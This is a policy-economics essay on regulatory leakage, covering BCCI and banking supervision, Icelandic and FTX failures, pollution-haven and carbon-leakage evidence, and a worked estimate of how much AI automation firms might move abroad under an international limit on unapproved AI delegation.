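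The European Union acted on one of Bingham's recommendations. A 1995 directive, which the Bank of England's *Annual Report under the Banking Act for 1995/96* lists as the "Post-BCCI Directive", required a bank to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office. Under this rule, Abedi would have had to move his managers to Luxembourg or incorporate BCCI in Britain. The directive also required supervisors to refuse a licence if a bank's links to other companies prevented effective supervision, and required auditors to report serious problems. The head-office rule works only if officials check where managers actually make decisions. The Bank of England did not establish this for BCCI until 1985, although BCCI had six floors of offices a short walk away.

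Supervisors also had trouble applying the 1992 standards. The Basel Committee (1996) published 29 recommendations for overcoming the obstacles, drawn up by a working group that included supervisors from offshore centres. Consolidated supervision is now one of the 29 principles in the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024).

These changes probably stopped other large banks from copying BCCI's structure, though it is hard to measure how much fraud they prevented. They would have done less to stop its use of front men, because a supervisor can consolidate only the companies it knows belong to the group. In 1985 Ghaith Pharaon bought Independence Bank in California for BCCI, apparently with his own money and an ordinary bank loan. American regulators did not realise until 1991 that BCCI was the owner, and the bank's failure the next year cost the deposit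 insurance fund at least $130 million.

### Iceland's foreign branches

Unlike BCCI, each of Iceland's banking groups had a home authority clearly responsible for it. By 2008 the three largest banks had assets of around ten times the country's annual output. One of them, Landsbanki, had attracted about 300,000 British savers through Icesave, an online account it ran from its British branch. Iceland isn't in the EU but applies EU banking law, which lets a bank licensed in one country open branches in the others without a new licence. Britain therefore could not simply refuse Landsbanki, though the Basel standards would have let it refuse a bank from a country outside this arrangement.

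In 2008 the British regulator pressed Landsbanki to move Icesave into a British subsidiary, much as Luxembourg had wanted for BCCI's branches in 1985, but the bank failed that October, before the move. Iceland's deposit insurance fund had far too little money to repay the foreign savers, so the British and Dutch governments paid them and spent years trying to recover the cost. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered it. In 2010 a commission appointed by Iceland's parliament found that the country's banks had given their largest owners unusually easy access to loans, so the home supervisor had also missed what was happening inside the banks.

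Iceland protected domestic deposits by moving them into new banks, but left the foreign branches' deposits in the failed ones. BIS's *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992), a study of BCCI's liquidation, shows that law can favour local creditors even without an emergency. Suppose a failed foreign bank owes $100 million at its American branch and $900 million elsewhere, and has assets of $100 million in the United States and $400 million elsewhere. American law uses the American assets to pay the branch's creditors first, so they are repaid in full while the others get 44 cents on the dollar. If every country pooled the assets, as British law tries to do, everyone would get 50 cents. Supervisors find it hardest to keep cooperating when a bank fails, because each can help its own residents at the others' expense.

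The Icelandic case shows that a home supervisor needs enough staff and money for the group it oversees. It is also a reason to let a host country require a local subsidiary, which has its own capital and answers to the host's supervisor. Kaupthing, another of the three banks, had a British subsidiary that also failed, but British officials had much more authority over it than over Icesave.

### FTX

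The cryptocurrency exchange FTX came closer to repeating BCCI. Its international exchange was incorporated in Antigua, its managers lived in the Bahamas, and its American exchange and sister trading firm, Alameda Research, were Delaware companies. Different accounting firms audited the two exchanges, and nobody audited Alameda. Alameda secretly used FTX customers' money. When many customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short.

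FTX was not a bank, so the Basel standards did not apply to it. It held a licence from the Bahamian securities regulator and others elsewhere, but no authority supervised the exchanges and Alameda together. The problem was more that consolidated supervision had not been extended to FTX than that the method was flawed, though this distinction may not have mattered to customers who treated FTX much like a bank.

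Japanese law made FTX's Japanese subsidiary keep customers' assets separate from its own, and those customers could start withdrawing them in February 2023, while most other FTX customers waited until 2025. To protect them, Japan needed a local company that it could inspect and assets that it could require that company to hold, but it didn't need to understand the whole group.

### An AI-run group with three homes

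Suppose the lender from the earlier example incorporates in one country, runs its agents on servers in a second and keeps its managers in a third. Like BCCI, it would face three authorities that each saw only part of the business. The first would have the company's accounts, the second could inspect the machines, and the third could question the managers. Each could reasonably claim that one of the others was in charge. The regulator in the managers' country might be best placed to act but, like the Bank of England in 1985, might prefer that they leave. The records would be easier to remove than BCCI's, because the lender could copy its logs to another country and delete the originals within minutes, without asking a regulator.

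But BCCI needed licences and offices in dozens of countries, and regulators could refuse each application. The lender may need a licence, but it can serve borrowers online without a branch, and a firm whose agents write software usually needs no licence. Auditors could also find traces of BCCI's deception by comparing its books with what borrowers and other banks said they owed. It is harder to check whether a person really considered 400 loan refusals, because a reviewer who clicked "approve" every ten seconds leaves much the same log entries as a careful one, except for the timestamps.

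The lender would also have less to hide than BCCI did. BCCI's managers committed fraud almost everywhere they worked, so any authority that discovered it had grounds to act. The lender's AI agents might refuse applicants without any human review and break no law in any of its three home jurisdictions. Even a supervisor that saw the whole group would then have no rule to enforce.

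## When only some countries tighten a rule, how much activity moves?

One bank, BCCI, can't show how much business leaves when only some countries tighten a rule. Economists have studied this most closely for pollution, because governments tightened environmental rules at different times and kept detailed trade statistics. Stricter rules shift some production abroad. The measured shifts are mostly small, but many of the rules were mild, and some governments gave firms valuable help to stay.

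### Two claims about pollution havens

Economists such as Copeland and Taylor (2004), in *Trade, Growth, and the Environment*, distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The pollution haven effect is that a country that tightens its environmental rules will import more, or export less, of the goods that are dirty to make. The pollution haven hypothesis is the much stronger claim that as trade becomes freer, dirty industry will concentrate in countries with weak rules. For that to happen, weak rules must outweigh most other reasons for choosing where to put a factory.

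Suppose strict rules add $10 to the cost of making a tonne of steel. Moving to a lax country would add $30 a tonne for most mills, because of worse ports and less reliable electricity, so nearly all of them will stay. A few that could operate abroad for only $5 more will leave. Their departure is a pollution haven effect, but the pollution haven hypothesis is false in this case because other costs outweigh the cost of the rules for most mills.

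There is fairly good evidence for the pollution haven effect, but little for the pollution haven hypothesis. In *Trade Liberalization and Pollution Havens*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2004) found that American imports shifted towards cleaner industries in the late twentieth century, as American manufacturing did. If dirty industries had moved to havens, one would expect imports to have become dirtier. They also found no sign that tariff cuts had affected polluting industries more than others. The equivalent hypothesis for tax havens is closer to true, because companies can book profits in a country without needing a port, ore or a workforce there.

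### Why early studies found so little

Before about 2000, most studies couldn't find even the weaker effect. A common explanation was that controlling pollution costs too little to matter. Across American manufacturing, the running costs of pollution control were below 2% of value added (what a firm's output is worth beyond the materials it buys). But small costs should still have small effects, and a few studies found the opposite of the expected pattern, with high-cost industries among the leading exporters. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) attributed these results mostly to the studies' methods.

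Many of these studies compared different industries at one point in time. A paper mill may spend heavily on pollution control but need to be near forests, so a country with plenty of timber can export paper despite strict rules. Comparing paper with clothing would then make pollution costs appear to increase exports. Levinson and Taylor compared each industry with itself over several years, which removes the effect of lasting advantages such as forests.

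Changes in foreign rules can also make the data misleading. If Canada tightens its rules, dirty American producers may win business from Canadian ones. Dirty production then makes up more of the American industry, so the industry's average pollution costs rise while imports fall, even though American rules haven't changed.

Trade can even lower the measured cost of a stricter rule. For example, a sector might consist of two equally large industries, one spending 1% of its value added on pollution control and the other 5%, for an average of 3%. New rules double these figures to 2% and 10%. If the dirtier industry then closes and Americans buy its product from Mexico, the sector's average falls to 2% while imports rise, even though the rules are stricter.

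Levinson and Taylor therefore needed something that changed how strict the rules were for an industry but had no other connection with its trade. They used geography. States set much of American environmental policy, and a state may become stricter because its other industries pollute more or because its residents get richer. For each industry, they calculated:

pressure for strict rules = sum over states of (pollution by other industries in the state × the state's share of the industry in 1977)

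If 60% of an industry was in Ohio and 40% in Texas, pollution by other industries in Ohio had a 60% weight in that industry's score. A second version used income per person. This approach fails if an industry is large enough to change its own state's policy, so they checked the results without states where the industry made up more than 3% of the economy. They also left out states on the relevant border, where factories might have moved to trade.

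Levinson and Taylor's data covered about 130 industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. When they only compared industries over time, a 1% rise in pollution costs was associated with a 0.2% rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.4% rise from Canada. With the geographical method, the figures were 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada. Although pollution costs roughly doubled as a share of value added in the average industry over the period, they attribute to those costs a change in net imports equal to only a tenth of the growth in trade.

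Later studies of American trade have found similar results, according to the survey in *Pollution Havens* (2022). But higher imports do not prove that pollution rose abroad by the same amount. A Mexican factory might supply its American customers by building a new production line or by selling them goods it would otherwise have sold in Mexico.

### The dirtiest industries were the hardest to move

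Averages across all industries also hide the few that respond strongly. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs, and so the most reason to leave, were also the least footloose, meaning the least able to move. Making cement, for example, is very polluting, but cement is so heavy and cheap that carrying it a long way by road can cost more than complying with a strict rule. Many firms that could have moved had little reason to, because their pollution-control costs were low.

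Once they allowed for this, Ederington and colleagues found a significant effect among polluting industries that were easy to move, and another for imports from developing countries. Most trade takes place between rich countries, so an average over all trade gives little weight to trade between countries whose rules differ most. The result for developing countries is a little hard to reconcile with Levinson and Taylor's larger response for Canada than for Mexico, though percentages of two very different trade flows are not easy to compare.

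By contrast, the lender from the earlier example has both a good reason to leave and little to move.

### How to calculate a leakage rate

The trade studies show whether activity moves, but a government also wants to know how much of its effort is wasted. The leakage rate measures this by dividing the increase in a restricted activity outside the regulated area by the reduction inside it. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) applies this measure to greenhouse gas emissions, where the regulated area is a group of countries with a climate policy.

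A simple case shows what the rate depends on. Some countries limit production of a good that sells at one world price, and their output falls by R units. The shortage raises the price by a small fraction, p. Producers outside the group respond by making more, and buyers everywhere respond by buying less. Let:

- S be the amount that outside producers supply before the limit
- D be total demand before the limit
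- e_s be the percentage by which outside supply rises when the price rises by 1%
- e_d be the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%

The two responses are then:

increase outside = e_s × S × p

fall in demand = e_d × D × p

Together they must equal the cut inside the group, or the market would still be short:

R = (e_s × S × p) + (e_d × D × p)

Dividing the increase outside by R gives the leakage rate, L. The price change appears in every term and cancels:

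L = e_s·S / (e_s·S + e_d·D)

Suppose total demand is 100 units, outside producers supply 10 of them and e_d is 1. If the price rises by 10%, buyers purchase 10 fewer units. When e_s is 1, outside producers add 1 unit, so inside producers must have cut 11 units, and leakage is 1/11, or 9%. When e_s is 5, outside producers add 5 units, so inside producers must have cut 15, and leakage is 5/15, or 33%.

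The table gives the rate for other sizes of the outside group, with D at 100 and e_d at 1.

| Outside supply (S) | Leakage if e_s = 1 | Leakage if e_s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 33% |
| 30 | 23% | 60% |
| 50 | 33% | 71% |

A small outside group can therefore cause as much leakage as one five times its size if it can expand five times as readily. Leakage also rises when buyers have few alternatives, from 9% to 33% in the first cell if e_d is only 0.2.

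Because p cancels, a stricter limit moves more production but does not necessarily raise the share that leaks. This holds only while e_s and e_d stay constant, and e_s will probably change. A foreign factory that already runs day and night can't produce much more this year, but its owner can build another within a few years. A large price rise could also justify the fixed cost of moving, even if a small one would not.

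The formula measures leakage of production, but climate policy aims to reduce emissions. If foreign factories emit twice as much per unit, a 33% leakage of production becomes a 67% leakage of emissions. But a firm that fits a cleaner furnace reduces emissions without producing less, so there is no lost output for foreign firms to replace. Similarly, the lender could hire reviewers and make as many loans as before.

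### What models predicted for carbon

Most forecasts of carbon leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which use equations to represent producers and consumers in many countries. A researcher adds a carbon price in some of the countries, solves the equations and compares emissions with and without the price. The results include leakage through trade, as when European steelmakers lose customers to foreign competitors. They can also include leakage through energy prices. If Europe burns less oil, oil gets cheaper, and other countries burn more.

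Branger and Quirion combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. Without any protection for industry, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. With a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6%.

The newest review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers research up to May 2024 and gives a higher average leakage rate of 27% for 25 modelling studies. Individual estimates range from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell outside the regulated area, for instance because cleaner technology spread. The average is higher partly because many of these studies look only at electricity or one heavy industry, where leakage may be worse than in the whole economy. General equilibrium models gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models.

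Chen and colleagues also find that covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowers the predicted leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. The formula gives a similar result. With e_s and e_d both at 1, reducing outside supply from 50 to 40 lowers leakage from 33% to 29%. The close match is partly luck, since the models include much that the formula leaves out, but both imply that the size of the group matters a great deal. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China, the main place that production would otherwise go, joins Europe's efforts.

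### What happened after Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was an early test, because it set binding emission limits for most rich countries and none for developing ones. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) calculated the carbon dioxide that factories emitted in making traded goods, including their parts and materials. They used a gravity equation, a standard model in which trade between two countries depends on factors such as their size and the distance between them, to estimate how that carbon changed when one of the two had a Kyoto commitment. An earlier version, which they described in 2010, covered 12 sectors and 38 countries from 1995 to 2005.

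Aichele and Felbermayr conclude that the Kyoto Protocol caused carbon leakage. Countries with Kyoto commitments imported about 8% more carbon, embodied in goods, from countries without them, and emissions per unit of those imports rose by about 3%.

Converting the 8% into a leakage rate requires knowing how much Kyoto cut the importing country's own emissions. If a country's imports from uncommitted countries contained 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide before Kyoto, an 8% rise would add 8 million tonnes. Leakage through these imports would be 20% if Kyoto had cut the country's own emissions by 40 million tonnes, but 80% if it had cut them by only 10 million tonnes.

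Many countries also ratified Kyoto in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization, and Chinese exports would have grown quickly in those years even without the treaty. The study allows for the fact that countries chose whether to accept commitments, but the treaty's effect is still difficult to separate completely from the export boom in China, the largest manufacturer without commitments.

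### What happened in Europe's carbon market

The EU's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, should have put more pressure on industry than Kyoto's national targets did. It caps the emissions of power stations and large factories. Each must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and firms can buy and sell allowances. A European factory therefore pays a carbon price that a competitor in Turkey or India may not.

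Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing*, found no evidence of leakage in trade. They combined international trade data with the EU's carbon market records, and measured trade both by value and by the carbon embodied in it. They tried four measures of how strict the policy was for each sector, on both net trade and trade between pairs of countries.

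Multinationals offer a more demanding test because they can shift production to factories they already have abroad. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, followed 1,122 companies, 261 of them under the EU system, from 2007 to 2014. The companies had reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit. Regulated companies did not shift emissions out of Europe, even in energy-intensive industries or towards countries with lax climate policy. Reporting was voluntary, so companies that did shift emissions may be missing from the data. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues claim only that "modest" differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage.

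*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change*, by Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls and Ulrich Wagner, may be the most informative study because it also shows what firms did instead of moving. It compares French manufacturers regulated under a carbon market with similar unregulated ones. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, the records ran from 1996 to 2012 and included energy use, accounts, trade and pollution-control spending. Regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in the market's first phase and 16% in the second. Their output and employment did not measurably fall, and they did not buy more from unregulated firms or from abroad.

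Colmer and his co-authors attribute this to investment. Suppose a better furnace costs €5 million and saves €400,000 of fuel a year. The owner may decide it isn't worth buying until a carbon price adds €300,000 to the annual saving. With the new furnace, the firm uses less fuel per tonne of output, so it has no reason to produce less. Firms might have run out of such cheap improvements if the policy had become much stricter, but they evidently still had some left in these years.

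### Where researchers did find leakage

Investment can respond before trade does, so aus dem Moore, Grosskurth and Themann (2019) used firms' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, as an early sign of relocation. The EU carbon market increased the assets of regulated manufacturers by 12.1% on average, which contradicts the fear that industry was leaving. The increase was only 2.1% for a group of multinationals that could relocate cheaply. These companies stayed in Europe but may have been building their new plants elsewhere.

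Chen and colleagues' pooled results fit this. They found no significant effect of carbon markets on international trade, but a significant effect on investment outside the regulated area. This effect was strongest in industries that trade a lot and need less capital, as Ederington and colleagues' work on footloose industries would predict. More recent research on European multinationals found that when a company's European operations faced higher carbon prices, emissions at its African subsidiaries rose and its investment in Europe fell, while its investment worldwide stayed the same.

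China's regional pilot carbon markets caused leakage at an average price of only about $5 a tonne. Regulated firms moved emissions to sister companies in parts of China without a carbon market, and put new investment there. Firms can probably shift work to a sister company in another province more easily than to one in another country, because the currency, language and legal system stay the same.

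American electricity moves even more easily. California's carbon market and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a scheme among north-eastern states, put a price on power-station emissions, but their grids connect to states with no such price. A utility can buy power from across the state line within minutes, and gas-fired plants there can run for more hours. In the studies that Chen and colleagues pool, coal-fired generation outside the regulated states rose slightly. Generation from other fuels seems to have risen more, though that estimate is very uncertain. In one model, leakage from California's market is 45%, and for electricity the forecasts and measurements roughly agree.

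So the response of outside supply, e_s in the formula, seems to explain more than the carbon price does. Power plants with spare capacity and a transmission line can respond at once, while a foreign steelmaker may need years.

### Why the forecasts were higher than the measurements

Outside electricity, the gap between models and measurements has several causes, and some of them give little comfort to a government planning stricter rules.

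One is that factories paid little for their allowances. The price was below €10 a tonne for most of 2012 to 2017, and governments gave factories most of their allowances free. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year and gets 90,000 free allowances. At €10 a tonne, it pays €100,000 for the other 10,000. At €80 with no free allowances, it would pay €8 million.

Free allowances don't remove the reason to cut emissions, because the factory can sell any that it doesn't need. But an owner who closed the factory and moved to Turkey would stop receiving them. They are worth €900,000 a year at the low price, so they partly work as a payment for staying. Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) says that low carbon prices and such protective measures can explain the limited evidence of leakage so far. It expects the risk to grow as governments withdraw the free allowances, and notes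 that some recent studies find more leakage at higher prices.

Low carbon prices may also have hidden leakage without making the leakage rate low. If a carbon price raises a factory's costs by half a per cent, even a leakage rate of 20% would move very little production. That shift would be hard to detect in trade statistics that rise and fall by several per cent a year with exchange rates and recessions. Like the price change in the formula, the carbon price mostly affects how much activity moves in total, which would help to explain why it made almost no difference to the leakage rate across the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

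The two kinds of study also measure different things. A comparison of regulated and unregulated firms can't capture leakage through a lower world oil price, because cheaper oil affects both groups. Models can include this effect, but their results depend heavily on assumptions about how readily buyers switch to foreign goods. Many also leave out capital movement between countries, so they omit the investment leakage that researchers later found.

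The European evidence gives good reason to doubt that a mild rule with compensation would cause mass relocation. It is much weaker evidence about a strict rule without compensation, because most of the data end by 2014 and no large economy had tried such a rule by then.

### The EU's border carbon charge

Europe is now moving towards that stricter version by replacing the free allowances with a charge on imports. Under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), importers of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser must buy certificates for the emissions from making them. The certificate price follows the price in the EU's carbon market, and importers can deduct any carbon price the producer already paid abroad.

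The EU required only reports from October 2023. The charge itself applies to goods imported since January 2026, although sales of certificates for them don't start until February 2027. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, explains that the charge phases in as free allowances phase out, between 2026 and 2034. Suppose an importer brings in steel whose production emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, exactly the level for which a European mill would once have got free allowances. At a constant €80 a tonne, the schedule in EU law gives these charges:

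| Year | Share of emissions charged | Importer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5% | €4,000 |
| 2030 | 48.5% | €77,600 |
| 2034 | 100% | €160,000 |

Steel from a dirtier mill would cost more from the start, because the importer also pays for all emissions above the European benchmark.

The charge is too new and too small for anyone to measure its effect on leakage. Judging by the models, it should reduce leakage but not stop it entirely. In Chen and colleagues' review, border charges lower the predicted leakage rate by about 8 percentage points, the same as the drop from 14% to 6% in Branger and Quirion's averages.

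Europe's carbon border charge applies a carbon price to imports as well as to European production. A steelmaker that moves to Turkey still faces the charge on everything it sells in Europe. The Turkish government could keep the money by introducing its own carbon price, much as a haven can keep the top-up tax. But the charge doesn't help a European mill compete for customers in Brazil, and that mill is losing its free allowances. A foreign company with one clean mill and one dirty one can also send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, without changing its total emissions. Because the charge covers only listed goods, a manufacturer might import a finished machine instead of the steel to build it.

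The schedule may not last. The EU planned to review its carbon market in the second half of 2026. Frontier Economics reports that the chemical industry and several member states had suggested slowing the rise in carbon prices or keeping free allowances for longer, and that some proposals would even have abandoned the market. Industries that feared leakage were asking for weaker rules years before the full charge was due to apply.

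### Bank lending in Britain

Lending should leak more easily than steel, since a competitor needs only money and staff to make a loan. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012), in *Does Macro-Pru Leak*, tested this with British capital requirements, which make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money. That money usually costs more than deposits, so a stricter requirement discourages lending. Regulators set a different minimum for each bank and changed it over time, so the researchers could see how each bank and its competitors responded.

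The requirements covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches in Britain, whose home supervisors set their capital requirements, as Iceland's did for Icesave. When the British requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less, and the foreign branches replaced about a third of the lost lending.

This is a large effect for a rule that made no bank leave. The branches were already in Britain, often competing for the same customers, so a regulator counting relocations would have missed the leakage. The estimate leaves out borrowers who went to a bank abroad or sold bonds instead, so total leakage may have been higher. Something similar could happen in the lender's home country if applicants turned to foreign lenders that had never been under the limit on AI delegation.

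Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) argue in a companion paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, that regulators need international cooperation to stop this kind of arbitrage. The Basel Committee had by then adopted a version of such cooperation for one requirement, the countercyclical buffer, which makes banks hold extra capital when lending grows dangerously fast. If Britain raises its buffer, the home supervisors of foreign banks are supposed to apply the British rate to those banks' loans in Britain, up to an agreed limit. A French bank then gains no advantage on that requirement by lending through a London branch. The arrangement depends on the French supervisor enforcing a rule that mostly benefits Britain, but France gets the same help in return when it raises its own buffer.

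## How much automation would leave under an agreement limiting AI delegation?

A limit on AI delegation would probably give firms a much stronger reason to leave than most pollution rules have, because labour costs them far more than pollution control does. Automated work is also easier to move than a steel mill. But a firm that leaves still needs customers, licences, courts, money and chips, and the countries it would leave have most of these. How much automation would move is therefore very uncertain, and depends heavily on which countries join and whether the rule covers sales to their residents.

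### Wages are a bigger prize than pollution costs

The average American factory's environmental costs were less than 0.5% of the value of its shipments in 2005, according to the World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*. Even the ten industries with the highest costs averaged about 3%, while labour costs were 16%.

Value added is a fairer base for comparison. Pollution control cost manufacturers 1.2% of value added in the United States, 2.2% in Canada and 0.8% in Mexico, according to Manufacturing.net's *Study*. Mexico has pollution rules too, so an average American manufacturer that moved there would have saved only about 0.4% of its value added.

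Labour's share in the United States was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to official figures in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. That was the lowest since records began in 1947, but still more than forty times the average cost of pollution control.

Escaping a limit on delegation wouldn't save a firm all of this, because it could still use AI at home with people approving the decisions. Take a firm with $100 million in value added and $53 million in wages. Suppose that, after computing costs, AI would cut its wage bill by a third with human approval and by half without it. Escaping the rule would then save about $9 million a year, or 9% of value added. If the firm also made $15 million in profit taxed at 25%, moving the profit to a haven with no tax would save at most $3.75 million.

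The third and the half are guesses, and the true gap could be much smaller. But even a 2% gap would be five times what the average manufacturer could save by moving to Mexico. The gap may also grow, because AI keeps getting cheaper and a reviewer's time does not. Better software could shrink it by helping a reviewer check more files properly in an hour.

### What holds firms in place

Some customers would avoid a supplier that had left to escape the rule. A bank that buys an automated service, for example, usually still answers to its own regulator for what the supplier does. Consumers are less careful, and few borrowers check where an online lender is incorporated.

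Licensing makes it harder for some businesses to avoid the limits by relocating. A country in the agreement could require human review as a condition of lending, practising medicine or selling insurance in its territory. Most countries don't require a licence to write software, so software work would be easier to move.

A lender also needs courts to collect from borrowers who stop paying. British law already makes a loan from an unauthorised lender generally unenforceable against the borrower. If the lender from the earlier example moved abroad and lost its licence, it might have to write off many loans it could have collected had it stayed.

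That would also make its financing more expensive, because a lender has to raise the money it lends, and investors pay less for loans that a court may not enforce. If moving raised its cost of funds by one percentage point on $100 million of loans, it would pay an extra $1 million a year. Fifteen reviewers at $60,000 a year each would cost $900,000, so it would do better to stay and hire them.

Chips limit how many firms can leave at once, because many firms moving to the same haven would bid up the rent of its servers. *AI regulation*, a 2025 law article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, expected the chip shortage to be easier to solve than the shortage of good training data. CNAS found that the chip shortage has lasted at least into 2026, but if the article is right about the longer run, chips will hold firms back for only a few more years. Data would restrain the lender less, because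 it rents a finished model and can copy its own repayment records abroad unless privacy law forbids it.

### What the leakage formula gives for AI

The leakage formula from the carbon studies can combine some of these forces, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs for AI. Suppose the agreement restricts work that AI agents do without anyone's approval. Suppose also that total demand for this work (D) is 100 units, and that suppliers outside the agreement provide 25 of those units (S).

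When the limit makes such work scarcer and more expensive, some buyers go without it and others accept work that a person has approved. The number e_d measures how strongly they respond, and is 1 here. The number e_s measures how readily outside suppliers expand. If scarce chips hold it to 0.5:

L = (0.5 × 25) / (0.5 × 25 + 1 × 100) = 12.5 / 112.5 = 11%

If outside suppliers can expand easily and e_s reaches 4:

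L = (4 × 25) / (4 × 25 + 1 × 100) = 100 / 200 = 50%

The lower figure seems more plausible for the first year or two. Leakage could later reach the higher figure as owners install new chips, which they can put in any country that has enough electricity and is allowed to import them. If a government found 11% leakage after a year, it might be premature to call the agreement a success.

The answer also depends on whether buyers accept approved work as a substitute.

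| | Poor substitute (e_d = 0.25) | Fair substitute (e_d = 1) | Good substitute (e_d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips (e_s = 0.5) | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Plentiful chips (e_s = 4) | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Leakage would be worst where waiting for human approval ruins the product. A trader has no use for an order that waited ten minutes for approval, while a borrower may be just as happy, or happier, with a loan that a person approved.

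Which countries join matters at least as much. Outside supply of 25 is close to the 28% of AI compute that has gone to countries other than the United States, so the calculation roughly describes an agreement that the United States joined and other countries with a lot of compute did not. If only the United States stayed out, S would be about 72. With e_d at 1, leakage would then be 26% with scarce chips and 74% with plentiful ones. Compute is an imperfect measure of the supply of automated work, since developers also use chips for training, but it is clear enough that leakage would be higher if the United States stayed out.

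### If the rule covers sales to residents

These figures are for an agreement that covers only domestic companies or servers. An agreement could also cover services sold to residents of participating countries, wherever the seller is. If officials could enforce that, a foreign lender would gain nothing by skipping review when it lends to those residents.

Work on goods would still leak under the wider rule. Suppose the agreement removes 20 units of unapproved work inside the parties, 15 in services for their residents and 5 in designing and making goods. With 50% leakage under the narrow rule, 10 units reappear abroad. Under the wider rule, only the work on goods can leak. Half of those 5 units reappear abroad, so leakage falls to 2.5 of the original 20 units, or 12.5%.

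The remaining leakage comes from foreign factories that let AI agents handle design, purchasing and scheduling, then export the goods to the parties. A customs officer can't tell from a chair whether a person approved the order for the wood. Europe's carbon charge also misses some finished products, but importers can at least estimate the emissions from the fuel and electricity a mill used. They have no similar way to count the unapproved decisions that went into a chair.

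The wider rule also doesn't help a party's firms compete in countries outside the agreement. A lender that must have people review its loan refusals at home and abroad could lose customers in those countries to a fully automated rival. The parties could exempt their firms' business in non-parties, but that would let the lender automate fully for everyone except the parties' own residents.

### Which activities would move first?

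The list below ranks activities from most to least likely to move under a rule that covers domestic companies and servers. The ranking is a judgement, since none of these activities has faced such a rule.

| Activity | Reason to leave | What holds it back | Would a rule on sales to residents cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software work | Approval of every change would need many staff | Clients' trust and privacy law | Yes, but officials would find it hard to check |
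| Trading on the firm's own account | Approval of every order would make fast trading impossible | Exchanges, brokers and the need for speed | No, because it has no customers |
| Online lending | Saves fifteen salaries in the example | Licence, courts, funding and payments | Yes |
| Hospital decisions | Saves some doctors' time | Patients, staff, buildings and medical licences | Yes |

Software development would leave first because its product is a file and clients already buy it from abroad. If a firm's AI agents made 2,000 changes to clients' programs a day and a reviewer could properly check 40, the firm would need 50 reviewers to check them all. At $100,000 each, they would cost $5 million a year. Setting up a company and renting servers in a haven would cost far less. Some clients would insist on human review anyway, especially for software that runs a power station or a bank, and those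 contracts might stay.

The trading firm has an even stronger reason to leave. If each approval took ten seconds, approving 100,000 orders a day would take 37 people working seven and a half hours each, and most prices would have changed before anyone approved the orders. But the fastest traders need their servers beside an exchange, and an exchange in a country that had joined the agreement could require human approval of orders as a condition of access. Slower traders could leave more easily, and many investment funds are already legally domiciled in the Cayman Islands. If the agreement covered sales to residents, trading would probably replace software at the top of the list.

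The lender could reincorporate as easily as the software firm, but it would risk more because its borrowers and the courts that make them pay are in its home country. It would most likely leave if it could keep its licence, which a carelessly drafted agreement might allow.

Hospitals can send some decisions abroad while treating patients locally. For years, American hospitals have sent night-time scans to radiologists in Australia and elsewhere. Those radiologists generally hold American licences, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, doesn't pay for work done outside the country. A hospital could also send scans to an AI system in a haven, but the radiology precedent suggests that licensing and payment rules could limit this even if the scans crossed the border freely.

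### When firms comply, evade or withdraw

Lancieri and his co-authors describe regulation as a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate activity in its territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule, which here means moving the activity to a laxer country while hoping to keep serving the original customers. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or extend the rule to conduct abroad.

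Suppose the lender earns $2 million a year from its home borrowers before paying for review or evasion. Operating from a haven adds $200,000 to its costs, and it loses $3 million if officials catch it.

| Situation | Annual cost of complying | Expected annual cost of evading | Lender's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers only domestic companies and servers | $0.9 million | $0.2 million | Evade |
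| Rule covers foreign sellers, with a one-in-three chance of detection | $0.9 million | $1.2 million | Comply |
| Rule covers foreign sellers and every loan, with a 70% chance of detection | $2.5 million | $2.3 million | Withdraw |

In the last case, both costs exceed what the lender earns, so it stops lending there. This moves no automation to a haven, but it leaves applicants with one fewer lender, which may be worse for them than an automated refusal.

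A company that expects the third step may never attempt to evade. Lancieri and colleagues think this partly explains why evasion seems relatively rare, even for digital services that could move easily. The rarity is more an impression than a measurement, and they give exceptions. Online casinos have long served people in countries that ban them. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence to copyright claims, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it took place outside Europe.

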